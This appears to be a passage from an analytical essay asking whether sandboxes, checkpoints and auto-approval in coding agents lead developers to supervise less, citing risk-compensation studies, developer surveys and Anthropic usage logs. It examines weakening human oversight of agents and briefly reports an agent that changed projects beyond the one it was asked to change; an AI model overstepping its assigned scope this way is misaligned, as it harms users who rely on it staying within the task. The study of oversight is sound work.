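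However, the vendor's choice partly reflects what users want. Cursor introduced its sandbox after watching users approve whole categories of commands in advance, and Anthropic built auto mode for people who were tired of clicking "approve". Some of those users would have stopped supervising each step anyway, and the new default may only have made them stop sooner. Because Cursor and Anthropic switched individual and business customers at different times, researchers could compare customers who had been switched with those who hadn't yet.

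## Why a safety net might make users less careful

A developer who still sees every permission prompt can supervise less by reading the prompts less carefully. A safeguard might encourage this through risk compensation, which researchers have mostly studied in road traffic. In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, Hedlund describes it as the theory that people "use up" the extra safety by taking more risks.

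Being less careful with a safety net may be rational. If a mistake does less harm, a minute spent preventing it brings less benefit, and the user may have a better use for that minute.

### Seat belts, taxi brakes and bicycle helmets

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in 1975. In the mid-1960s, US regulators began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment in cars. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the research, reports that he also found that accidents damaging property increased and that the burden of accidents shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

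Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. Equipment that makes a crash less deadly reduces the risk of driving fast, so drivers drive faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster, and the extra speed might cancel a little of the added safety or all of it. Drivers can be better off even while pedestrians, whom the equipment doesn't protect, face faster cars.

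Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the equipment's direct benefit far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his original study "a primitive piece of work", but he maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

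National death rates are a poor way to settle the question, because much else about driving changes over 25 years. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so the driver can still steer. The brakes had done well in tests, but taxis with them were in slightly more accidents than the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Drivers with antilock brakes also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions.

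Because the brakes were randomly assigned, the results can't be explained by reckless drivers choosing the better ones. It is harder to tell what the drivers were thinking. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers offset the benefit of better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. A driver may brake later to make use of the better brakes, but may also stop paying attention without knowing it.

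The evidence on bicycle helmets mostly goes against risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In one of those two, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer task that involved inflating a balloon, but they were not cycling, and the helmet offered no protection in the task. None of the best-designed studies, which measured changes in how people actually cycled, supported risk compensation.

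Ten of the 23 studies suggested that cyclists with helmets behave more safely than those without, perhaps because cautious people are more likely to wear them. Comparing developers with and without sandboxes could mislead in the same way. In one Norwegian experiment, cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues warn that this doesn't show they had sped up when they first started wearing a helmet. Likewise, if developers became more careful when their sandbox was turned off, that wouldn't prove they had become less careful when they got it.

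Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging when people are likely to offset a safeguard. In Vrolix's account, they are roughly:

- **Visibility:** people notice the safeguard.
- **Effect:** it changes how the task goes, or how risky the task feels.
- **Motivation:** people have something to gain by behaving differently.
- **Control:** they are free to do so.

Antilock brakes plausibly meet all four conditions for a taxi driver, who can feel them working and reaches the next fare sooner by driving faster. A helmet is just as noticeable, but a cyclist may have less to gain from wearing one, because tired legs limit speed with or without it.

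### What a sandbox leaves users free to do

Whether users know about a sandbox depends on how they got it. Someone who set up Claude Code's sandbox or started an agent with Docker's command knows it's there. But Codex uses a sandbox by default, and Cursor added one in an update, so some of their users may never have heard of it. These users still see fewer prompts, but if they supervise less, the reason isn't risk compensation, because they can't feel protected by something they don't know about.

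For users who know about it, a sandbox makes a large difference, because commands that used to wait for the user's approval run at once and the agent is less able to damage the rest of the computer. Many of these users also have a clear motive to supervise less, since they wanted the sandbox in order to avoid interruptions.

A sandbox gives developers good reason to stop worrying about deleted home folders, but those who also stop checking whether the date fix is correct have overestimated its protection. A sandbox could also lead developers to check the code more carefully, since they have fewer dangers to watch for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends sandboxing partly because it makes agents "much easier to oversee".

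Control is the condition a sandbox meets least well, because the sandbox removes some of the user's choices. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, `npm test` runs without a prompt, so the developer can't approve it carelessly. Risk compensation can only affect the choices that remain, such as how closely to read the other prompts, how much of the output to watch, how large a task to hand over and how many network addresses to allow.

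### How checkpoints work

Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each message from the user and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes the snapshots about 30 days after saving the session's last one.

To go back, the user types `/rewind`, or presses Esc twice when the input box is empty. The user then picks one of their messages from a menu of all those in the session and chooses whether to restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code removes the agent's edits but keeps the discussion that led to them, which is useful if the idea was right but poorly carried out. The menu lists only messages, so the user can't use it to return to a point between two edits that came from the same message.

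In the earlier bug fix, rewinding to the original request would restore `dates.js` but wouldn't remove the package that `npm install` downloaded, because rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. If the agent had rewritten `dates.js` with a shell command instead of the editing tool, rewinding wouldn't restore that file either. If it had made all its changes that way, the menu wouldn't offer to restore the code at all, and the developer may only then learn about this limit.

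According to Anthropic, rewinding also doesn't undo most edits made by Claude Code's subagents, which are helper agents that each take on part of the work. This gap matters for long tasks, and the developer has to undo those edits with Git.

Other products save different things. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include the project's database as well as its files, but rolling back leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, restores the complete earlier state of any file its agent has edited, which also removes any changes the developer has since made to that file by hand. OpenDev, the terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps a log of its last 50 file operations for quick undo. It also saves a snapshot to a hidden Git repository at every step in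 which the agent changes files, so a developer can go back one step at a time.

### What vendors promise

When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in Claude Code in September 2025, it told users that they could "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they could always return to an earlier state of the code. Users can be just as careful with a larger task, but the agent usually does more between their checks.

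In the announcement, Anthropic also called checkpoints "especially useful" alongside subagents and background tasks. But according to its current documentation, rewinding can't undo most subagent edits. Anthropic did say from the start that checkpoints don't cover shell commands, and it advised people to use version control as well.

Kiro's November 2025 announcement, *Never lose your way* by Vogel and Kiuna, is more explicit about supervision. Vogel and Kiuna write that without checkpoints, a developer might spend longer reviewing each change than it would take to write the code. With checkpoints, they argue, the developer can think about the bigger picture "instead of carefully controlling every step". They also describe trying different approaches as "risk-free", though they explain that restoring a checkpoint can wipe out the developer's own edits. Their argument comes very close to describing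 risk compensation, but they present it as a benefit.

Replit promises "fearless experimentation". That may be reasonable for a prototype that nobody uses yet, but an app with customers has a live database, which Replit's ordinary rollback doesn't restore.

Companies that build agents could respond to easy recovery as users might, by taking less care. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that if agents can reliably reverse their mistakes, developers will have less reason to check beforehand what the user wanted. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data. Still, some products already tie approval to whether changes can be recovered, as Codex does for folders under version control and Claude Code's auto mode does for edits inside the project. Users of either product may supervise less without thinking about recovery themselves, because the vendor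 has already taken it into account.

### Checkpoints and Hedlund's conditions

A checkpoint is a better test of risk compensation than a sandbox because it doesn't remove any prompts. If developers read prompts less carefully after getting checkpoints, having fewer prompts to read can't be the direct cause. They also keep full control over how carefully they answer. Their motive is the same as with a sandbox, since reading takes time they would rather spend on something else.

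The visibility of checkpoints varies by product. Claude Code saves them automatically, but users have to know about `/rewind` to use them. Kiro marks each checkpoint in the chat with a line and a "Restore" button. If visibility matters as much as Hedlund thought, Kiro's users should be more likely than Claude Code's to become less careful, even though both products let users undo the agent's edits.

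Vrolix reports a hypothesis from the transport researcher Rune Elvik that measures that prevent accidents reduce people's caution more than measures that make injuries less severe. One explanation is that drivers notice better brakes whenever they use them but don't notice an airbag until they crash. By that reasoning, a checkpoint should cause less carelessness than a sandbox, because it helps only after a mistake. But rewinding is much easier to try than an airbag, so a developer can do it several times in an afternoon and may soon come to rely on it.

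No vendor appears to have published figures on how often developers rewind, or on whether they read prompts less carefully once they have checkpoints. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* says only that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, and gives no figures. Kiro has checkpoints in its desktop editor but not in its web or mobile versions, so Amazon could compare users who have checkpoints with those who don't, although people probably use the versions for different work.

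The closest thing to usage data is a set of public reports collected in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026). Hapuarachchi searched for accounts of people using recovery features in real work, across 38 coding agents and similar systems. Of 15 reports about rollback or undo, only one described a full recovery. In another, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another agent, found that reverting undid the main agent's changes but not those of its subagents.

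Much of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. Developers who rewind successfully have no reason to report it, so one in 15 isn't a success rate. The reports do show that undo features can cover less than users expect.

Even an accurate count of rewinds would be a poor measure of how careful developers are. Frequent rewinding could mean that they now catch mistakes after the fact instead of at the prompt, or that they are trying more ideas. A checkpoint could also make developers less careful even if they never use it, just as an airbag that never inflates can make a driver feel safer.

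### When is a prompt worth reading?

A simple calculation shows how a checkpoint could change a sensible developer's behaviour. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that reading a permission prompt properly takes 10 seconds, that 1 action in 500 is harmful, that reading catches half of the harmful ones, and that a harmful action costs 5 hours of repair work. The average time saved by reading one prompt is:

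chance of harm × share that reading catches × cost of a harmful action

That is 1/500 × 1/2 × 18,000 seconds, or 18 seconds. Reading takes 10 seconds, so it's worth doing.

Suppose a checkpoint cuts the time lost to a harmful action from 5 hours to 20 minutes, including the time to notice the problem, rewind and repeat the lost work. Reading then saves an average of 1/500 × 1/2 × 1,200 seconds, or 1.2 seconds. Reading still takes 10 seconds, so the developer saves time on average by pressing Enter without reading.

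But two other changes have nearly the same result. Reading saves 1.8 seconds if the model becomes ten times safer, with no checkpoint, or if the model stays the same but the developer is tired and catches only 5% of harmful actions.

| Situation | Chance of harm | Share that reading catches | Cost of a harmful action | Average saving from reading | Average loss over 500 unread actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
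| Starting point | 1 in 500 | 50% | 5 hours | 18 seconds | 5 hours |
| Checkpoint | 1 in 500 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Safer model | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 5 hours | 1.8 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Tired reader | 1 in 500 | 5% | 5 hours | 1.8 seconds | 5 hours |

The last three rows would look the same in a log, because in each the developer approves prompts almost instantly. Only the first of the three is risk compensation. With a checkpoint or a safer model, the developer loses half an hour or less over 500 actions. The tired developer loses 5 hours and would be better off with a break or fewer prompts. The 5% is plausible, since testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment refused about that share after 50 or more prompts.

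The developer with the checkpoint lets through twice as many harmful actions as before but loses far less time overall. Before the checkpoint, the developer spends 83 minutes reading 500 prompts and loses another 150 minutes, on average, to the harmful actions that slip past. With the checkpoint and no reading, the total is 20 minutes. Peltzman described a similar pattern for drivers, with more accidents but less harm in each.

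Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which endangered pedestrians. Checkpoints could similarly endanger other people if developers consider only their own time when deciding whether to read a command. If an unread command sends customers' data to the wrong place, rewinding won't bring it back, and most of the harm falls on the customers.

The 20-minute figure also holds only if the developer notices the problem soon. A developer who finds the bug a week later may have to choose between fixing it by hand and throwing away a week of later work. With these numbers, reading becomes worthwhile again once the average harmful action sets the developer back more than about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

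People don't do this calculation at every prompt, but some seem to weigh similar things. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Others hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less, which seems more like the taxi drivers' inattention than a calculation.

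The limits of checkpoints could help researchers tell the causes apart. In Claude Code, rewinding undoes edits but not shell commands, so a developer who understands this should skim prompts to approve edits but keep reading prompts to approve commands, where reading still saves 18 seconds. A developer who is tired or simply trusts a better model would probably skim both. A developer who wrongly believes that rewinding undoes everything would probably do the same, so a study would also have to ask people what they think their checkpoints cover.

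## What developers say about sandboxes, rollback and their own caution

Some developers say a sandbox makes them less attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Three said they pay less attention to permission requests when the agent works in a controlled environment. These are first-hand reports of something like risk compensation, though from only three people.

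Salerno and colleagues then turned the interview findings into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permission requests. The published results don't include how many of the 107 pay less attention in a sandbox, but they do include what people said they would approve there.

### Saying yes more often in a sandbox

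Respondents could choose several conditions that make them more likely to grant a request:

| Condition | Share more likely to grant the request |
|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

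The 82.2% figure shows that isolation makes developers more willing to approve requests, which is reasonable if isolation makes the actions less dangerous. They may still read the requests just as carefully. For example, a developer can read a command that deletes a folder, see that the folder exists only inside a throwaway container, and approve it for that reason.

The percentages also don't show how strongly each condition affects anyone. They measure how many people chose a condition, so someone whose decisions hardly depend on isolation counts as much as someone who approves everything inside a container. The wording of the conditions also affects the results. A sandbox is a safeguard that constrains risky actions, yet at least 29 people chose isolation without choosing safeguards.

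Of the 107 developers, 61.7% say they would not give an agent access to sensitive data under any conditions, and 56.1% say the same about administrator rights.

The evidence on rollback comes from the interviews. One interviewee relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes but still prefers to make justified deletions personally. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider whether an action can be undone, and suggest that permission prompts show this. They report no survey figure for how many people are more willing to approve a reversible action.

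### Three people with several reasons each

The three interviewees who pay less attention in a sandbox also gave other reasons for relaxing. One gave three reasons that would apply even without a sandbox: there were too many requests to go through, similar requests had become familiar ("I stopped caring"), and an agent needs less watching once it has performed reliably several times. Another trusted the tools more as they matured. The third mentioned the vendor's reputation.

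Their inattention also seems selective. They give the agent more freedom inside the workspace but still require approval for anything beyond it. That division is sensible when the main danger lies outside the workspace, which isn't always the case. One of the three had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed other projects as well. A sandbox around that workspace wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it already had access to those projects.

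Another interviewee reported being more cautious outside a controlled environment. This is weak evidence of risk compensation, as is the fact that cyclists slow down without their usual helmets. Work outside the sandbox may also be riskier to begin with, which could explain the extra caution.

### How closely developers say they watch

In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. At least ten people must have chosen both, so some developers watch some tasks closely and others hardly at all. About half (52.3%) said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts.

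If limits lead people to watch less, people who set limits should be more likely to let the agent run unmonitored. The survey collected the answers needed to check this, but Salerno and colleagues published only the totals. One respondent linked the two in a written comment, asking for agents confined to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't need constant attention. That comment describes a future product the respondent wants, and it is one of only 21 written comments.

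Respondents more often linked how closely they watch an agent to the task. Of the 107, 70.1% said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they supervise less once an agent has proved reliable. Lack of time, fatigue or the amount of text leads 42.1% to sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning.

People's ratings of their own caution depend on how the question is worded. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but on a question about how they handle requests, only 47.7% said they read them carefully. While 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, only 25.2% said on another question that their attention was limited or had declined. Salerno and colleagues consider the 33.6% figure a likely underestimate.

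Even 47.7% may be too high, because few testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, although those testers may have felt they had less to lose in a test environment. People also can't report lapses they never notice. *Looks Fine to Me* describes users who stay involved in a session but check only surface signs, such as whether the agent has finished or the application runs.

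### What would persuade developers to hand over more

The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues included an open question about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. The researchers coded 175 answers, many of which fell into more than one category:

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | correct work, self-checking, knowledge of the project | 66% |
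| Observable | showing what the agent does and why, asking instead of guessing | 35% |
| Bounded | permissions, required approvals, security safeguards, protection of sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible | rollback, checkpoints, sandboxes | 19% |

In total, 59% of the answers asked for at least one of the last three. The categories don't closely match the products, so this figure isn't strong evidence that safeguards lead to less supervision. Wu and colleagues put sandboxes under "reversible", along with rollback, because they count them as a way to limit damage. The 34% for "bounded" includes people who want the agent to stop for approval at certain points, which is a request for supervision. One developer did explicitly link limits to less supervision, wanting to decide what the agent can access and change "without having to supervise every action".

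The survey also asked developers which one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both this question and the one about autonomy, 32% mentioned bounds in their answer about autonomy and 12% in their answer about improvements. For reversibility, the figures were 13% and 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bounds therefore seem to matter to developers specifically when they think about giving agents autonomy, and the evidence for this is weaker for rollback.

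It's a little odd that developers asked for checkpoints, because 79.2% of respondents used Claude Code, which had offered checkpoints for almost a year by the time of the survey. Some may not have known about `/rewind`, and others may have wanted something that also undoes shell commands. In either case, the existing checkpoints hadn't given them the confidence they were asking for.

Developers would also still have most of their usual reasons to step in if the agent ran in a sandbox. Asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% said it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it changed more than they requested. Fewer mentioned files it shouldn't touch (35%) or risky or destructive commands (34%). Sandboxes mainly help with those last two problems. Rollback can help with the others, but only after the developer notices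 that something is wrong.

A smaller survey in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar priorities. Of 21 experienced users, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 10 about security vulnerabilities. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, while two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened, which is closer to how a sandboxed agent behaves.

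### Approving actions without close review

Developers' reported behavior is less cautious than these wishes suggest. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, and 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one of them without close review.

Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. A developer can check every changed line and still approve the commands that produced it without looking at them closely. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after) were a partial exception, since they less often approved four of the seven kinds of action without close review.

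Knowing about the dangers wasn't associated with closer review either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could increase both the number of incidents they heard about and the number of actions they approved. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven kinds of action.

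If people skipped prompts mainly because they felt safe, those who knew of incidents should skip fewer. The result is therefore some evidence, though not decisive, against a sense of safety as the main cause. Developers who know the dangers may be more likely to work in a sandbox, where skipping a prompt is more reasonable, and the published results don't break the answers down by sandbox use. Wu and colleagues also suggest that developers may move their attention from the prompts to the agent's output, which 57% say they watch.

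Some people take risks even though they don't feel protected. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an agent developer said that everyone knows the practice is dangerous, "but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". In the same study, 80.8% rated enforcing limits on high-risk actions outside the prompt, through measures such as sandboxing and explicit human authorization, as effective, but some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit the agent's performance.

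### No link between safeguards and autonomy

Wu and colleagues also tested whether people who give agents more autonomy use more safeguards. Respondents rated how independently their agents work on each of 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), and reported which safeguards they use. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant link between autonomy and safeguard use.

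The survey did not find that developers who have a safeguard report granting agents more autonomy. A simple compensation account predicts this link, because a safeguard should make people more comfortable granting autonomy. The link should also appear if people first decide to grant more autonomy and then add a safeguard as a precaution. The survey did find that developers who grant more autonomy also approve more actions without close review, in 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a kind of action.

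It isn't clear that the test included sandboxes. Judging by the paper's numbers, it seems to have covered ten safeguards, but the paper names only some: requiring approval or warnings before risky actions (63% of respondents), restricting the agent's access (53%), extra human review for high-risk changes (50%), and apparently logging or auditing its actions (20%). "Restricting access" might cover a sandbox, but it might also mean withholding a password. Required approvals and extra review are forms of supervision, so people who use them should, if anything, report less autonomy. Even if the test included sandboxes, combining them with these measures makes it a poor test of whether protection against an agent's mistakes leads people to supervise less.

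Even with sandboxes on the list, a real effect could be hidden by a selection effect. Suppose that 100 developers are cautious and 100 are relaxed, that cautious developers are more likely to use a sandbox, and that a sandbox raises everyone's autonomy rating by 0.4 points:

| | With a sandbox | Without a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developers | 70 people, average rating 2.9 | 30 people, average rating 2.5 |
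| Relaxed developers | 30 people, average rating 3.9 | 70 people, average rating 3.5 |
| All developers | average rating 3.2 | average rating 3.2 |

The sandbox changes everyone's behaviour in this example, but a one-time survey shows no difference between people with and without a sandbox.

The sample is also too small to rule out modest effects. Suppose 100 respondents use a safeguard and 100 don't, and autonomy ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. One test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. But with 110 tests, five or six would be significant by chance, so Wu and colleagues applied a stricter threshold. If only one of the links were real, the difference would have to be about three-quarters of a point to have the same chance of being detected.

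The null result still has some value despite these limits, because the survey was large enough to find dozens of links between autonomy and careless approval. A large effect of safeguards on autonomy would probably have shown up too, at least for the safeguards on the list. However, respondents rated both autonomy and their approval habits, so some of those links could come from people who tend to pick high numbers. The study offers some evidence against this, since autonomy in documentation and research work showed no link with approval habits.

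### Developers who don't know they have a sandbox

A survey can compare developers who use sandboxes with those who don't only if respondents know which group they are in. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked 68 users of coding agents whether they had ever used an isolation environment for their agents. Twenty-six currently used one, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. One reason, given by seven of those 35, was that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. These seven may well have been working in a sandbox even though they answered that they had never used one.

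Mistakes like this usually make a real link look weaker than it is. They could be common, because 26 of the 68 respondents used Codex, which sandboxes commands by default. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so developers in general may know even less about their sandboxes.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it. Of the seven who had stopped using one, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey had no questions about oversight, so it doesn't show whether those seven went back to reading prompts more carefully.

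Deliberate use of a sandbox can't explain all the careless approval that developers report. If 64% of developers often approve something without close review, and 51.5% have never knowingly used a sandbox, at least 15% are in both groups. This lower bound is rough because it assumes that figures from two quite different samples apply to the same population.

### Accepting autonomy in principle and granting it in practice

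Developers' answers about what would make them delegate more to an agent are also weak evidence. The question prompts people to name something, and a safeguard is easy to name. Someone who sincerely wants rollback before delegating more might get it and keep working the same way, or might delegate more next week without it because of a deadline.

Developers can also insist on an approval step but not use it carefully. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers which parts of their work they wanted AI to handle. In 74% of 1,535 coded responses, the developer would accept AI only if a person approved its work or did more of it themselves. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed keep a similar approval step but often don't review the work closely.

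The two surveys also differ on how much the task matters. In the Microsoft survey, developers accepted much less autonomy for design and planning than for writing code, partly because they saw mistakes there as hard to reverse. This fits the idea that people hand over more when they can undo the result. But Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers actually grant, and found that differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation, compared with 27.6% for differences between developers. They suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task, and that applying one permission setting to a whole session or project, as agents do, encourages this.

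Those differences between developers are another reason to suspect a selection effect. In the Microsoft survey, people with a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Comparing sandbox users with everyone else would understate the sandbox's effect if such people are also less likely to set one up, but overstate it if they adopt every new tool early, sandboxes included.

An experiment by Ting Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, shows that people's behaviour can differ widely from their intentions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to them. Most of the actions that overstepped the user's wishes then went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

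### Watching less without a safety net

Developers also describe watching less for reasons unrelated to sandboxes or rollback. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. These users rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The researchers think this is because the users split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly, and then reviewed the result. Anthropic didn't add checkpoints to Claude Code until September 2025, so any interviewees who used it weren't relying on its checkpoints.

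One participant did mention working in a sandbox, describing it as a secure place to experiment because nobody can be sure how an agent will behave. This participant used the sandbox because they distrusted the agent and wanted to learn how it works.

Planning is another reason developers give for supervising less. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work and analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Their participants distinguished monitoring an agent from simply waiting for it. While waiting, one planned the next task and another watched YouTube. In the Reddit threads, developers said a well-structured plan let them stop monitoring and wait, in some cases leaving agents to run "for days without interruption".

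These developers may not have reduced their total effort, since they spend more of it before the agent starts and also check its work afterwards. In the first 30 threads that Park and colleagues coded, 366 of the 1,114 relevant excerpts were about reviewing finished work, 204 were about planning and 73 were about monitoring. The researchers chose threads that discussed supervision a lot, so the counts don't show how developers in general divide their time. But a survey with questions only about watching the agent or reading its prompts would miss most of the supervision these developers describe.

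## How experience and better models change supervision

Developers may also supervise less because they know the agent better or because the agent has improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures relevant to both, drawn from logs of interactive Claude Code sessions. It divides sessions into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

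| Measure | Less experienced, or earlier | More experienced, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | about 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
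| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds |

Nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth occurred in a very small share of turns.

### What counts as full auto-approval

In the post, Anthropic describes full auto-approval only as letting Claude run "without any manual approval". That could mean that the user turned on a setting such as bypass mode, or that no permission prompt happened to appear.

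A setting such as bypass mode could plausibly explain the rise between new and experienced users. Anthropic later found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, a share between those for the two groups. Auto mode was released too late to have contributed.

If Anthropic instead counted every session without manual approvals as "fully auto-approved", the count would include sessions in which a developer only asked how the code works, since reading files needs no approval. It would also include sessions in which every command ran inside the sandbox in auto-allow mode, so sandboxes could have directly raised the share of fully auto-approved sessions.

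Allow rules would also make prompt-free sessions more common with experience, even if the developer never made another decision about permissions, because the rules carry over between sessions.

Anthropic also points out that manual approval was still the default, so part of the rise may come from users learning how to give the agent the independence they had wanted it to have from the start. That part would reflect familiarity with the settings more than trust in the model.

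### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more often because they supervise differently. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the higher interruption rate is a sign that experienced users are still watching.

But the users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Suppose that 40 of 100 experienced users auto-approve everything and never interrupt, while the other 60 approve by hand and interrupt 15% of their turns. The average would still be 9%, even though nobody was watching the auto-approved sessions. Anthropic's post doesn't include the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions, which would settle this.

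Interruptions may also have replaced refusals. In Manual mode, users can stop Claude by refusing a prompt, but under full auto-approval they can only interrupt. If a user refuses 3% of prompts, the rate Anthropic reported in August, about 11% of turns with four prompts would contain a refusal. If refusals don't count as interruptions, this user would refuse or interrupt on up to 16% of such turns, compared with 9% for an experienced user who sees no prompts. People could therefore be interrupting the agent more often but stopping it less often overall.

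If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long as new users' turns, a rise from 5% to 9% in the share of turns interrupted leaves the number of interruptions per minute unchanged. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Users' reasons for interrupting give the watching explanation some support. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which usually requires following the work. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which someone could notice after time away from the screen. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. None of the common reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that.

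The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but users still don't interrupt 91% of turns. The logs also don't record whether anyone was looking at the screen.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. A user who has stopped watching can still answer these questions, which preserves some supervision without requiring much attention. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

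Supervision doesn't necessarily increase with the difficulty of the work. Anthropic found that on its API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One reason Anthropic gives for the difference is that approving every step gets harder as the number of steps grows, whether or not the user trusts the agent.

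### Who reaches 750 sessions

The rise from 20% to 40% could also happen without anyone changing their behaviour. Imagine 1,000 new users, of whom 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. Auto-approvers are more likely to become heavy users, so 8% of them reach 750 sessions, compared with 3% of the manual users:

| | New users | Users who reach 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always auto-approve | 200 | 16 |
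| Never auto-approve | 800 | 24 |
| Share who auto-approve | 20% | 40% |

This is a pure selection effect, and it requires auto-approvers to be about 2.67 times as likely as manual users to reach 750 sessions. A difference that big is less surprising here than it would be in most products, because the bar is unusually high. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, so users had to average about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750.

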